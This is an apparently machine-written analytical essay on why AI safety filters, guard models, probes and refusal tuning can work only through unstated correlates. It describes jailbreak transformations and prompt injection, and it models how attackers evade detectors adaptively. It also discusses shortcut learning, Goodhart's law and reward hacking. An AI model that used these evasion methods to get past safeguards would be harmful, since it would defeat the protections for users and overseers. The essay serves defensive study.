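# Safety techniques that work by accident because they proxy for an unstated property

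## Safety techniques and the things they measure

A perplexity filter blocks a message to a language model if its wording is too improbable. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested one that blocked every machine-made attack string but none of the plainly worded harmful requests, even though both kinds of message asked for the same kinds of harmful help.

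Developers build safety techniques like this filter into or around language models to stop them from helping with weapons or fraud and to keep outsiders from turning them against their own users. Each technique has a target property, which is what its makers say it detects or ensures, such as the harmfulness of a request. It also has a signal, which is what it computes, such as a score, a threshold crossing or a refusal. The signal is a quantity or event inside a computer, while the target property usually concerns people and what they could do with an answer.

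### Training a model to refuse

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a text. It writes a response by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first pre-train the model to predict the next token across a vast amount of internet text. Pre-training does not teach it which requests to decline.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the usual training sequence. The model first goes through supervised fine-tuning, where it trains on a fairly small set of ideal responses. Next is reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the main model trains to produce responses that the second model scores highly.

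Refusal tuning is the part of this work that concerns harmful requests. Developers show the model such requests paired with refusals, and they usually mix in harmless requests paired with helpful answers so that the model does not end up declining everything. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training tries to make small as

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_i \ell(x_h^i, y_r^i; \theta) + (1-\alpha) \sum_j \ell(x_b^j, y_a^j; \theta)$$

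Here $x_h$ is a harmful query and $y_r$ its refusal, $x_b$ is a harmless query and $y_a$ a helpful answer, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss $\ell$ is large when the model gives the desired response a low probability, and in its simplest form it is the negative logarithm of that probability. Reducing the loss therefore makes refusals more likely after the harmful examples and helpful answers more likely after the harmless ones. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two kinds of example, and at $\alpha = 1$ the model trains only on refusals.

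One variant puts a few words of agreement before the refusal, so the model also practises declining after a compliant start. Another replaces the example refusals with a reward that is given or withheld according to a fixed rule for whether the response is harmful.

An observer can measure the refusals of a model tuned in this way, but the model does not output a separate harm score. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) defines refusal probability as the total probability that the model gives to a fixed set of refusal responses. Xue and colleagues use a cruder method for their evaluations, searching the response for stock phrases like "Sorry, I cannot".

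### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) formalise this in *SoK*. The attacker applies a transformation $\mathcal{T}$ to a harmful prompt $P_{\text{harm}}$ to get the jailbreak prompt $P_{\text{j}} = \mathcal{T}(P_{\text{harm}})$. The jailbreak succeeds if the model's response $R$ to $P_{\text{j}}$ fulfils the malicious intent of the original prompt, in which case $\text{Judge}(R, P_{\text{harm}})$ is true. The judge compares the response with the original prompt, not the rewritten one, because the transformation may have changed the text so much that the intent is hard to recognise. The attack success rate, the most common figure in this literature, is the share of attempts that succeed.

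The transformation can be almost anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, gives examples in which the attacker writes the request in Morse code, translates it into Swahili, or splits it into innocent-looking questions and asks them in separate conversations. Other attackers use an optimiser, a program that tries many strings of tokens to find one that, when appended to the request, makes the model start its response with something like "Sure". The machine-made attack strings in the opening example were found this way.

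A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in data that a model processes, meant to redirect the model. The user may be the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. NIST explains that prompt injection can work because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's message and any web page or email the model has fetched all arrive as one run of text. OWASP, a software-security organisation, publishes a list of the main risks of language-model applications, and its entry *LLM01* gives the example of a résumé with a hidden instruction to describe the candidate as excellent. When a recruiter asks a model to summarise the résumé, the summary praises the candidate whatever the rest of the document contains.

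Sources use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" differently. OWASP treats jailbreaks as "direct" prompt injections. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) lists harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections separately, which is clearer here because a person can ask for something harmful in ordinary words, without any trick.

### Where each technique sits

Xu and colleagues sort safety defences by where they act: before the message reaches the model, in the system prompt, in the model's parameters, during generation, or after the response is complete.

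An input filter comes first. It examines the prompt before the model does, and it may be as simple as a list of banned words. The perplexity filter is a more elaborate case. Perplexity is a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text, and a higher value means a more surprising text. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, its logarithm is

$$\log \text{ppl} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

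that is, the average of the negative log probabilities that the model gives to each token in view of the tokens before it. If the model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Fluent prose has a low perplexity and a random jumble of word pieces has a very high one. Jain and colleagues aimed their filter at attack strings from optimisers, which are often gibberish.

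A guard model is a separate model that labels prompts or responses as harmful or not. It can stand on either side of the main model. Llama Guard, from Meta, is a well-known one; *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes it as a classifier trained specifically to detect harmful content in conversations with language models. The form of the signal differs a good deal from one guard to the next:

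- WildGuard writes out a verdict, which a program then parses into a yes or a no.
- ShieldGemma gives a probability that the text breaks a stated policy. *AERIC* (2026) runs it under four policies (dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material) and takes the highest of the four probabilities as the score.
- OpenAI's Moderation API, according to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, along with a flag for each category. OpenAI does not disclose the cut-off that turns a score into a flag.
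- The guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) follows a response as the main model writes it and gives, at every token, the probability that the response so far is unsafe. One token with a very high probability is enough to trigger it, and so are two in a row at a lower level. Once it has fired, the verdict stands for the rest of the response.

A probe works inside the main model. As a language model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token at each of its layers. These numbers are its activations, and a probe is a small classifier trained on them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind trained to pick out prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. The simplest type multiplies each token's activations $x_j$ by a learned list of weights $w$ and averages the results over the prompt:

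$$f = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top} x_j$$

A standard function then converts $f$, plus a constant, into a score between 0 and 1. Developers adjust the weights to reduce the probe's errors on many prompts labeled "misuse" or "not misuse". Probes are attractive because they cost little to run. The main model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds only a little arithmetic, whereas a guard model of similar size to the main one could double the cost.

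Refusal tuning has no position of its own along the route, because its effects are in the model's parameters.

Sandboxes matter mostly for agents. An agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model, carries out the actions the model selects, such as running code or sending an email, and feeds the results back to it. A sandbox is a restricted environment meant to keep the agent from affecting anything outside it. It permits or blocks each operation the agent attempts, such as opening a file or a network connection, according to rules set in advance, rather than by scoring the text.

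| Technique | Target property its makers state | Signal it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | The prompt contains an attack string from an optimiser | Average improbability of the tokens, against a threshold |
| Guard model | The prompt or response is harmful | A trained model's "unsafe" label or probability |
| Probe | The prompt seeks a particular kind of harm, such as a cyberattack | A score from the main model's activations, against a threshold |
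| Refusal tuning | The model declines harmful requests | The probability of a refusal, given the prompt |
| Sandbox | The program cannot affect anything outside | Permission or denial for each attempted operation |

Developers rarely rely on one of these techniques alone. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) uses the common term defence-in-depth for combining several, so that one may catch what another misses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an example that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe screens every exchange between user and model and passes the suspicious minority to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate guard model. Only the second stage can block the response. Both stages examine the prompt and response together, because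 a response that is harmless on its own may be harmful as an answer to a particular question.

### Thresholds and errors

Most of these signals are scores, and to turn a score into a decision, someone must set a threshold above which the system acts. Suppose a detector gives the following scores to ten prompts, five of them harmful.

| Prompts | Scores |
|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 |
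| Harmless | 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags four of the five harmful prompts and one of the five harmless ones. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it wrongly flags, is 20%. Its false negative rate, the share of harmful inputs it misses, is also 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 cuts the false positive rate to zero, but the detector then misses two harmful prompts. At 0.25, it catches all five harmful prompts but wrongly flags two harmless ones.

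No threshold gets all ten right, so somebody has to decide which error is worse. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of the two error rates on a separate set of prompts, with the most weight on false alarms over ordinary traffic. They also try a version with two thresholds, which uses the probe's score alone when it is very high or very low and sends everything in between to a full language model. Cunningham and colleagues set a threshold so that their classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with a chatbot. Rates that low are necessary because nearly all traffic on a public service is harmless. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a service that handles a million harmless messages a day wrongly flags about a thousand of them.

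AUROC describes how well a detector ranks prompts, whatever the threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The ten prompts make 25 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. The harmful prompts that score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 each beat all five harmless ones, the one at 0.60 beats four, and the one at 0.30 beats three. That makes 22 pairs out of 25, an AUROC of 0.88. A perfect ranking would give 1 and coin-flipping about 0.5. A value below 0.5 means a reversed ranking, with harmless prompts tending to score above harmful ones. (The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of harmful prompts caught against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area beneath it equals the probability just described.)

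All these figures come from testing one detector on one set of prompts, and the prompts in use may be different. A distribution shift is a change in the mix of inputs between testing and use that no one made to defeat the technique. For example, a detector tested on short questions might be used in a product where people paste in whole reports. An adaptive attack is one the attacker designed with knowledge of the defence or adjusted based on the defence's responses.

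## What it means for a safety technique to work by accident

A detector can do well on a set of test prompts without responding to harm at all. It only has to respond to some other feature that most of the harmful prompts in the set share and most of the harmless ones lack. Saying exactly when this has happened takes three variables, each true or false for a given input. $H$ is the target property, for example that a prompt is harmful. $S$ is the signal, for example that the detector flags the prompt. $C$ is an unstated property, some feature other than $H$, such as odd spelling. A technique succeeds by accident when all of the following hold:

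1. $S$ follows $C$. Among prompts that are alike in $C$, the detector flags harmful and harmless ones at about the same rate.
2. $C$ and $H$ nearly always went together in the tests.
3. The people who justified the technique said that it detects or ensures $H$, and did not mention $C$.

If $C$ and $H$ always occur together, no test result can show which of them the signal tracks. Finding out requires inputs that have one without the other.

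| | $C$ present | $C$ absent |
|---|---|---|
| $H$ true | Common in the tests | Deciding case: does the technique still catch it? |
| $H$ false | Deciding case: does the technique still fire? | Common in the tests |

Suppose a detector flags 95% of prompts that have $C$ and 2% of prompts that lack it, whether or not they are harmful. In the test set, 98% of the harmful prompts have $C$, and so do 2% of the harmless ones. The share of harmful prompts it catches is then

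$$P(S \mid H) = P(S \mid C)\,P(C \mid H) + P(S \mid \neg C)\,P(\neg C \mid H) = 0.95 \times 0.98 + 0.02 \times 0.02 \approx 0.93$$

and the same sum for harmless prompts gives a false positive rate of about 4%. Those are respectable figures. Yet the detector catches only 2% of harmful prompts that lack $C$, and it flags 95% of harmless prompts that have it. The averages hide this because so few test prompts fall into either group.

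Whether a success is accidental depends on what someone claims the technique does. Jain and colleagues offered their perplexity filter as a defence against attack strings generated by optimisers, so the plainly worded harmful requests it let through do not count against their claim. Those requests would count against a company's claim that the same filter detects harmful requests in general.

Sometimes only one of the deciding cases can occur. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives an example from arithmetic. The Fermat test checks whether a whole number $n$ is prime. It takes a random smaller number $a$, divides $a^n$ by $n$, and passes $n$ if the remainder is $a$. Every prime passes. Most other numbers soon fail, but a few, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every $a$. The smallest is 561, or $3 \times 11 \times 17$. It passes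 because subtracting 1 from each of these factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. Someone who tried the test on random numbers might never meet a Carmichael number. But ARC imagines a person who uses the test to search for a large prime with some further feature that is rare among primes and common among other numbers. That search could easily end in a Carmichael number.

### Lemons and limes

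Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C and was once the leading cause of death among sailors on long voyages. The British Admiralty adopted a daily ration of lemon juice in 1795. The naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 and two from 1806 to 1810, according to Chick's *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin*.

Nobody knew about vitamins, and many people thought citrus juice cured scurvy because it was acidic. In 1800 the naval physician Thomas Trotter wrote to a medical journal that he had cured scurvy with citric acid crystals, which he thought as powerful as fresh fruit and recommended as cheaper than juice (*Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid*). Pure citric acid contains no vitamin C, so something else must have cured his patients, perhaps fresh food or traces of juice in the crystals.

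Around 1860 the Admiralty replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. Limes are sourer, so the belief in acidity made the change look like an improvement, but that was probably not the main reason for it. Maciej Cegłowski, on his blog Idle Words (2010), calls the motives "mainly colonial", because the limes came from British plantations. Lloyd (1963), in *The Conquest of Scurvy*, finds the reason hard to establish and suggests that limes were cheaper and that the word *acida* in their botanical name misled people.

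Choosing a ration can serve as a test for foods that prevent scurvy. $H$ is that a food prevents scurvy, $C$ is that it is acidic, and $S$ is that the authorities accept it. Lemons have both $H$ and $C$. Lime juice was nearly a case of $C$ without $H$. *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918) reports animal experiments in which fresh lime juice was about a quarter as potent against scurvy as fresh lemon juice. One monkey developed severe scurvy on a small daily dose of lime juice and recovered on the same dose of lemon juice. Preserved lime juice, the kind that sailors drank, was useless. Raw cabbage is a case of $H$ without $C$, and Chick reports that it was about as good as lemon juice, weight for weight.

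Evidence against acidity predated the switch by over a century. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind divided twelve scurvy patients into six pairs and gave each pair a different treatment. One pair had vinegar and another had elixir of vitriol, a medicine made with sulphuric acid. The pair that ate oranges and lemons recovered best by far.

The navy took so long to notice its mistake because steamships had shortened voyages. Scurvy appears after four to eight months on a poor diet, and by the 1860s few sailors spent that long away from fresh food, so their health didn't show whether the juice worked. In 1875 George Nares led an expedition to the Arctic with plenty of lime juice, and his men suffered badly from scurvy at the end of their first winter. An expedition that left in 1850 with lemon juice had spent two years there with very little scurvy. An official inquiry into the Nares disaster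 reached no satisfactory conclusion, and about forty years passed before a search of Admiralty records revealed the switch from lemons to limes.

Acidity does not quite fit the definition, because Trotter and others openly named it as the reason lemons worked, though they were wrong. Voyage length fits better, because lime juice's good record depended on ships reaching port soon, and nobody stated that condition when recommending it. With a preventive measure like this one, $S$ is the good outcome people observe, and it can persist for years after the protection has gone.

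An expedition to Franz Josef Land in the 1890s produced both deciding cases. Men who ate fresh bear meat and took no lime juice stayed well, while the crew on the ship ate preserved meat, took lime juice every day and developed scurvy. Many doctors rightly stopped trusting lime juice as a preventive, but they wrongly concluded that tainted meat caused scurvy. The deciding cases can show that a technique follows the wrong property without showing what the right one is.

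### The blank border

In the second example, from machine learning, the researchers found the unstated property by direct inspection. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. By 2017 researchers had proposed detectors for such images, and Carlini and Wagner (2017) broke ten of them in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*.

One detector, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, used principal component analysis. This method describes an image by its weights on a list of components, ordered from those along which a collection of images varies most to those along which it hardly varies. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that adversarial images have more weight on the last components than natural images do. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and got the same result.

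They then found that the detector was picking up faint marks around the edges of the images. Each MNIST image is a digit centred on a 28 by 28 pixel grid, so the pixels around the edge are almost always blank. The last 74 of the 784 components sit almost entirely on those pixels and account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variation in the collection. A program that makes adversarial images adds faint changes everywhere, including the edge.

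Carlini and Wagner ran the same comparison on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures of objects such as trucks, and found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images. These pictures have no blank border to mark. They also produced $H$ without $C$ on the digits by making adversarial images that changed only the early components, and the detector missed them. A natural digit with a faint smudge at the edge would be an example of $C$ without $H$, because it would put weight on the same last components.

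The cause of a failure on new data is not always so clear. Another detector in the same study estimated how typical an image was of its supposed class, on the theory that adversarial images would look untypical. It worked on the digits, but on CIFAR-10 the adversarial image scored as *more* typical than the original 80% of the time. The signal clearly did not follow the target property on CIFAR-10, but Carlini and Wagner could only suggest why the detector had worked so well on the digits.

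### Noise, declared proxies, luck and secrecy

A noisy measure of the right property also makes mistakes, but they are spread across all kinds of cases. If a detector responds to harm and errs on a random tenth of all prompts, it will still get about nine in ten right in each of the deciding cases. Fresh lime juice was roughly this kind of noisy success. It was a weak remedy for scurvy, but it contained the right substance, so more of it would have helped, unlike more vinegar.

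People also use proxies openly. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives step counts as a proxy for health and citation counts as a proxy for good research, and grants that such measures can be useful when the real thing is too complicated to measure. If a doctor recommends a step counter but adds that it misses swimming, the third condition fails because the doctor has said what the number depends on. It also fails for mathematicians who use the Fermat test and know about Carmichael numbers.

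Accidental success also differs from a lucky result, which tends to disappear when someone repeats the test. The border effect persisted when a second team repeated the test with a stronger attack, and it would have persisted through a thousand more trials on MNIST, because every image in the collection had the same blank edge. A larger sample from the same source makes the result look more certain but doesn't help separate $C$ from $H$.

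A safety technique that works by accident most closely resembles security through secrecy. Someone who hides a spare key under a flowerpot knows that the security of the house depends on burglars not knowing where the key is. When a technique works by accident, the defender doesn't know what its success depends on, so they can't guard that secret or find out that it has leaked. An accidental success can become security through secrecy once the defender learns why it works. For example, anyone who kept using the border detector after 2017, hoping that attackers had not read the paper, was relying on secrecy.

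### Validity and luck

Psychologists met this problem long before AI developers did, when they tried to test for traits such as anxiety and intelligence, which can't be observed directly and have no agreed standard of measurement. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) that a correlation with one outcome is not enough to validate such a test. Researchers also have to set out a theory of how the trait relates to behaviour and to other traits, then check whether the scores fit its predictions. Watching people take the test provides further evidence. If students lose marks on a mathematics test because they misread the questions, their low scores don't show that they are weak at mathematics.

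The interpretation of a safety technique's score needs its own evidence. If a detector catches 93% of the harmful requests in one test set, the claim that it "detects harmful requests" is still a theory, with consequences the test set may not have tested. For example, the score should stay high when someone rewords a harmful request and fall when someone keeps the wording but removes the harm. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added in 1959 that a measure should not correlate with things it isn't meant to measure, and that agreement between two measures means less when both use the same method. Two guard models that agree may have learned the same shortcut, a feature that predicted the label in training but doesn't make a request harmful.

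Philosophers came to a similar problem by asking what knowledge requires beyond true belief. In an example of Bertrand Russell's, a man looks at a stopped clock at a moment when it happens to show the right time. His belief is true, but most philosophers deny that he knows the time, because he was right by luck. Robert Nozick, in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), tried to rule out such luck with two conditions, both of which the man's belief fails. The first, now called sensitivity, is that the person would not hold the belief if it were false. The second is that the person would still hold the belief if it were still true in slightly different circumstances.

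Nozick's conditions translate almost word for word into the two deciding cases. The first case tests whether the detector would still flag a given prompt if the prompt were harmless, and the second tests whether it would still flag the prompt if the same harmful request were worded differently. Nozick's conditions add a focus on one input and its altered versions. A high detection rate on separate sets of harmful and harmless prompts can't be used to determine the result in either case.

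ARC's main worry is a failure of sensitivity. Suppose an AI system chooses actions because a model predicts that cameras and other sensors will then show a good outcome. An action that corrupts the sensors would lead to the same readings as one that achieves a good outcome, even if the actual outcome were bad. ARC hopes to detect such cases from differences in how the model produces its prediction internally.

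Later philosophers, including Ernest Sosa and Duncan Pritchard, preferred a condition they called safety, which is unrelated to AI safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, given how the person formed it. A mistake by the border detector is a fairly remote possibility as long as every image comes from MNIST and no attacker knows about the border. It could easily happen if the detector is given colour pictures or an attacker is searching for that mistake.

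### Objections to the label

One objection is that every measurement is a proxy. A thermometer shows the length of a column of liquid, not temperature itself, so on this view thermometers also work by accident and the label distinguishes nothing.

But the definition allows a signal to differ from its target. It concerns what happens when $C$ and $H$ stop correlating. Within a thermometer's working range, the length of the column and the temperature stay correlated for physical reasons that its makers can state, and the makers print the range on the instrument. Neth distinguishes proxies that respond to part of what makes up the target, as a step count responds to one part of health, from proxies that respond to something else that happens to correlate with the target. Marks in the border are the second kind, since they play no part in making the classifier err. A proxy of the first kind contains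 some of what people want, but even it can go wrong once they start to maximise it, which is the concern behind Goodhart's law.

The objection is correct that there is no sharp line. A detector might catch 60% of harmful prompts that lack $C$ and 90% of those that have it, so that it tracks both harmfulness and $C$ to some extent. The two rates are then more informative than the label.

The other objection applies only to harm, which has no exact definition. Guard models use different policies and categories, and sensible people disagree about individual requests. Without a definite $H$, it seems meaningless to say that a detector follows something *other* than $H$.

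But vagueness cannot be the source of the problem, because the same thing happens when the target is exact. "Prime" has an exact definition, and "adversarial example" nearly does, since the altered image must lie within a small measured distance of the original and receive a different label. Vague terms also have enough clear cases to build both deciding tests. A request for help poisoning a neighbour is harmful in any spelling, and a string of random letters is harmless however low a probability a language model assigns it.

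A developer can also replace $H$ with "breaks this written policy", which is easier to settle, but this raises the question of whether the policy captures the harm that people care about. The objection still applies to borderline requests. If careful reviewers cannot agree whether a particular chemistry question is harmful, nobody can tell whether a detector that flags it has responded to the harm or only to the chemistry.

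## How distribution shift and adaptive attack break a correlation

A detector that responds only to $C$ can lose most of its value while the detector itself stays the same. Let $t$ be how often it fires on messages that have $C$, and $f$ how often it fires on messages that lack $C$. The sum from the previous section for the share of attacks it catches is then

$$P(S \mid H) = P(C \mid H)\,t + \bigl(1 - P(C \mid H)\bigr)\,f$$

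The values of $t$ and $f$ depend on the detector. $P(C \mid H)$, the share of attacks that have $C$, depends on the people writing the attacks. With $t = 0.99$ and $f = 0.05$, the catch rate changes as follows:

| Attacks that have $C$ | Calculation | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.05 | 97.1% |
| 50% | 0.50 × 0.99 + 0.50 × 0.05 | 52.0% |
| 5% | 0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.05 | 9.7% |

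The formula is a straight line with slope $t - f$, here 0.94, so each ten-point drop in the share of attacks with $C$ lowers the catch rate by 9.4 points. A wider gap between $t$ and $f$ usually means better test results, but it also makes the line steeper, so the detectors that follow $C$ most closely lose the most catch rate when that share drops.

The false positive rate has the same form, with $P(C \mid \neg H)$, the share of harmless messages that have $C$, in place of $P(C \mid H)$. If that share is 1%, the false positive rate is 5.9%, whatever the attackers do. Suppose a service receives a million harmless messages and a hundred attacks a day. When the share of attacks with $C$ falls from 98% to 5%, the detector catches 10 attacks a day instead of 97, but its daily flags fall only from about 59,497 to 59,410. Nobody watching that total would notice. A change in the harmless traffic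 is much easier to spot, because if $C$ spread to 20% of harmless messages, the false positive rate would rise to 24% and users would complain.

### Drift

$P(C \mid H)$ can fall without anyone trying to defeat the detector. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected dated jailbreaks and ordinary chatbot prompts from February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month and did not update it. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They assumed that the attackers either did not know about the detector or made no effort to avoid it. They attribute the rise to chatbot developers training their models to resist known jailbreaks, which meant attackers needed new ones to get past the chatbots.

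The speed of this drift is uncertain because much of the data is simulated. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks are random draws from 76 templates on a website where users voted for their favourites, and the draws follow a simple model of how people choose templates.

Shift can also be sudden. Piet and colleagues retrained another version of the detector every week, and it caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks in the collection. But it caught only 12% of prompts made with GCG and 9% of those made with AutoDAN, two programs that generate attack strings automatically. Nobody had aimed either program at this detector. It missed most of their prompts because its training data contained nothing like them.

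### Attackers who copy what gets through

In an adaptive attack, the attacker lowers $P(C \mid H)$ on purpose. An attacker who knows what $C$ is can remove it, which lowers the catch rate to $f$, or 5% in the example.

Attackers can get almost the same result without knowing what $C$ is. Suppose they write each day's attacks in the style of the ones that got through the day before. If a share $q$ of today's attacks have $C$, the share among the survivors, and so among tomorrow's attacks, is

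$$q' = \frac{q(1-t)}{q(1-t) + (1-q)(1-f)}$$

The share of attacks with $C$ falls from 98% on the first day to 34% on the second and 0.5% on the third, while the catch rate falls from 97% to 37% to 5.5%. Attackers can learn to avoid $C$ by looking at which attacks get through, since nearly all of those lack it.

Even 5% may be too favorable to the defender, because if the detector always gives the same result for the same text, an attacker who finds one message that passes can send it again word for word.

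The calculation assumes that attacks without $C$ work as well as attacks with it, which is not always true. A perplexity filter, for instance, is harder to evade if attackers struggle to make strings that are both fluent and effective. But defenders have often overestimated such difficulties. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In the original evaluations, most of these defences had attack success rates near zero.

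Fomin treats tests for distribution shift and tests against adaptive attackers as complementary. A detector that works on unfamiliar data can still fail against an attacker who searches for its gaps, and the attacker may find a gap that several layers of defence share.

### Why training produces shortcuts

When a detector follows $C$, its developers usually did not intend it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use a small experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* to show how this can happen. They trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their location. Shape would have worked equally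 well on the training pictures, and so would counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain the same thing with a formula. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let each feature $\phi_i(x)$ be a number computed from the input, such as how furry an image looks. In its simplest form, the loss that training reduces is

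$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,y \cdot \Bigl(b + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x)\Bigr)\Bigr]$$

where the $w_i$ are weights, $b$ is a constant and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data. If a feature tends to be positive when the label is $+1$ and negative when it is $-1$, giving it a positive weight lowers the loss. The formula has no term for *why* the feature and the label go together.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* showed that a model can learn to classify images from features people can't see. The researchers slightly altered each image in CIFAR-10 so that an existing model mistook it for another class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the training set looked mislabelled. A new model trained on it still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures, so the alterations must have contained patterns that really do predict the class. *Adversarial Samples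 Are Not Created Equal* (2026) qualifies this account by distinguishing attacks that use such patterns from attacks that exploit blind spots in one particular model. An attacker may therefore get past a detector even if it relies on no shortcuts.

Several things can lead a model to rely on a shortcut when the real feature is also in the data. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that image models can favour features that are easy to extract more than those features' predictive power justifies. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), models tend to learn the shortcut when the relevant features are noisier. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) finds that models can rely on a shortcut even when another feature determines the label perfectly and the shortcut predicts it less well.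 The usual logarithmic loss contributes to this because it keeps falling as a model grows more confident in the right answers, so a shortcut can still reduce it after the model has every training label right.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) mathematically analyzes a simple case. The true label depends on two inputs together (it is positive when exactly one of them is), while the shortcut predicts the label on its own. During training, the shortcut competes with the true feature and eventually suppresses it. Harm often depends on combinations too. For example, "kill a process" and "greet a neighbour" are harmless, but "kill a neighbour" is not.

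Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers and simplified models, so it doesn't show how much a particular guard model relies on shortcuts, but it does give a reason to expect some reliance. Collecting more data may not help, since Geirhos and colleagues note that large datasets usually contain shortcuts too. People can also select for shortcuts without training anything. A team that tries several filters and keeps the one with the best test score is choosing whatever predicts the label in that test set.

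### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy used for it. They describe four kinds:

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest scores also picks favourable noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
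- Extremal: selection leads to conditions unlike those in which anyone observed the relationship. A wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design limit, for example.
- Causal: the person using the proxy intervenes in a way that breaks its link to the goal. Suppose good answers tend to be long because they are informative. As *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) points out, rewarding length may then produce longer answers that are no better.
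- Adversarial: someone with different goals causes the collapse. In a well-known story about colonial India, officials paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Adaptive attacks are a form of adversarial Goodhart. Distribution shift is closest to extremal Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant compare to prediction outside the range of the data, but drift that nobody is optimising for is not strictly a Goodhart effect. The difference matters in practice because an optimiser searches for the places where the correlation is weakest, while drift reaches them only by chance.

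An adversary can use any of the other mechanisms. Removing $C$ from an attack is a causal intervention that changes $S$ without changing $H$. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) calls this gaming and distinguishes it from improvement, in which people respond to a classifier by changing the thing it is supposed to predict. Someone who gets past a filter by making their request harmless has made an improvement, which is not a problem for the defender.

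### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a formal definition of a proxy that works until someone optimises it. Their setting is reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, by trying to earn a high reward. Let $R$ be the true reward, $\tilde{R}$ the proxy reward, and $J(\pi, R)$ the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns over time. They start from a base policy that stands for ordinary behaviour. The proxy is $r$-correlated if

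$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde{R} - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, \tilde{R})}{\sigma_{\tilde{R}}} \cdot \frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)}{\sigma_{R}}\right] = r > 0$$

where each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, calculated only over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did, that is, when $J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$.

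One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a program controls a few of the cars. The true aim is to shorten everyone's commute, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But when they trained the program to maximise average speed, its cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic already on the highway could move freely. The score for the true aim fell from about −2,300 under human-like driving to about −57,400.

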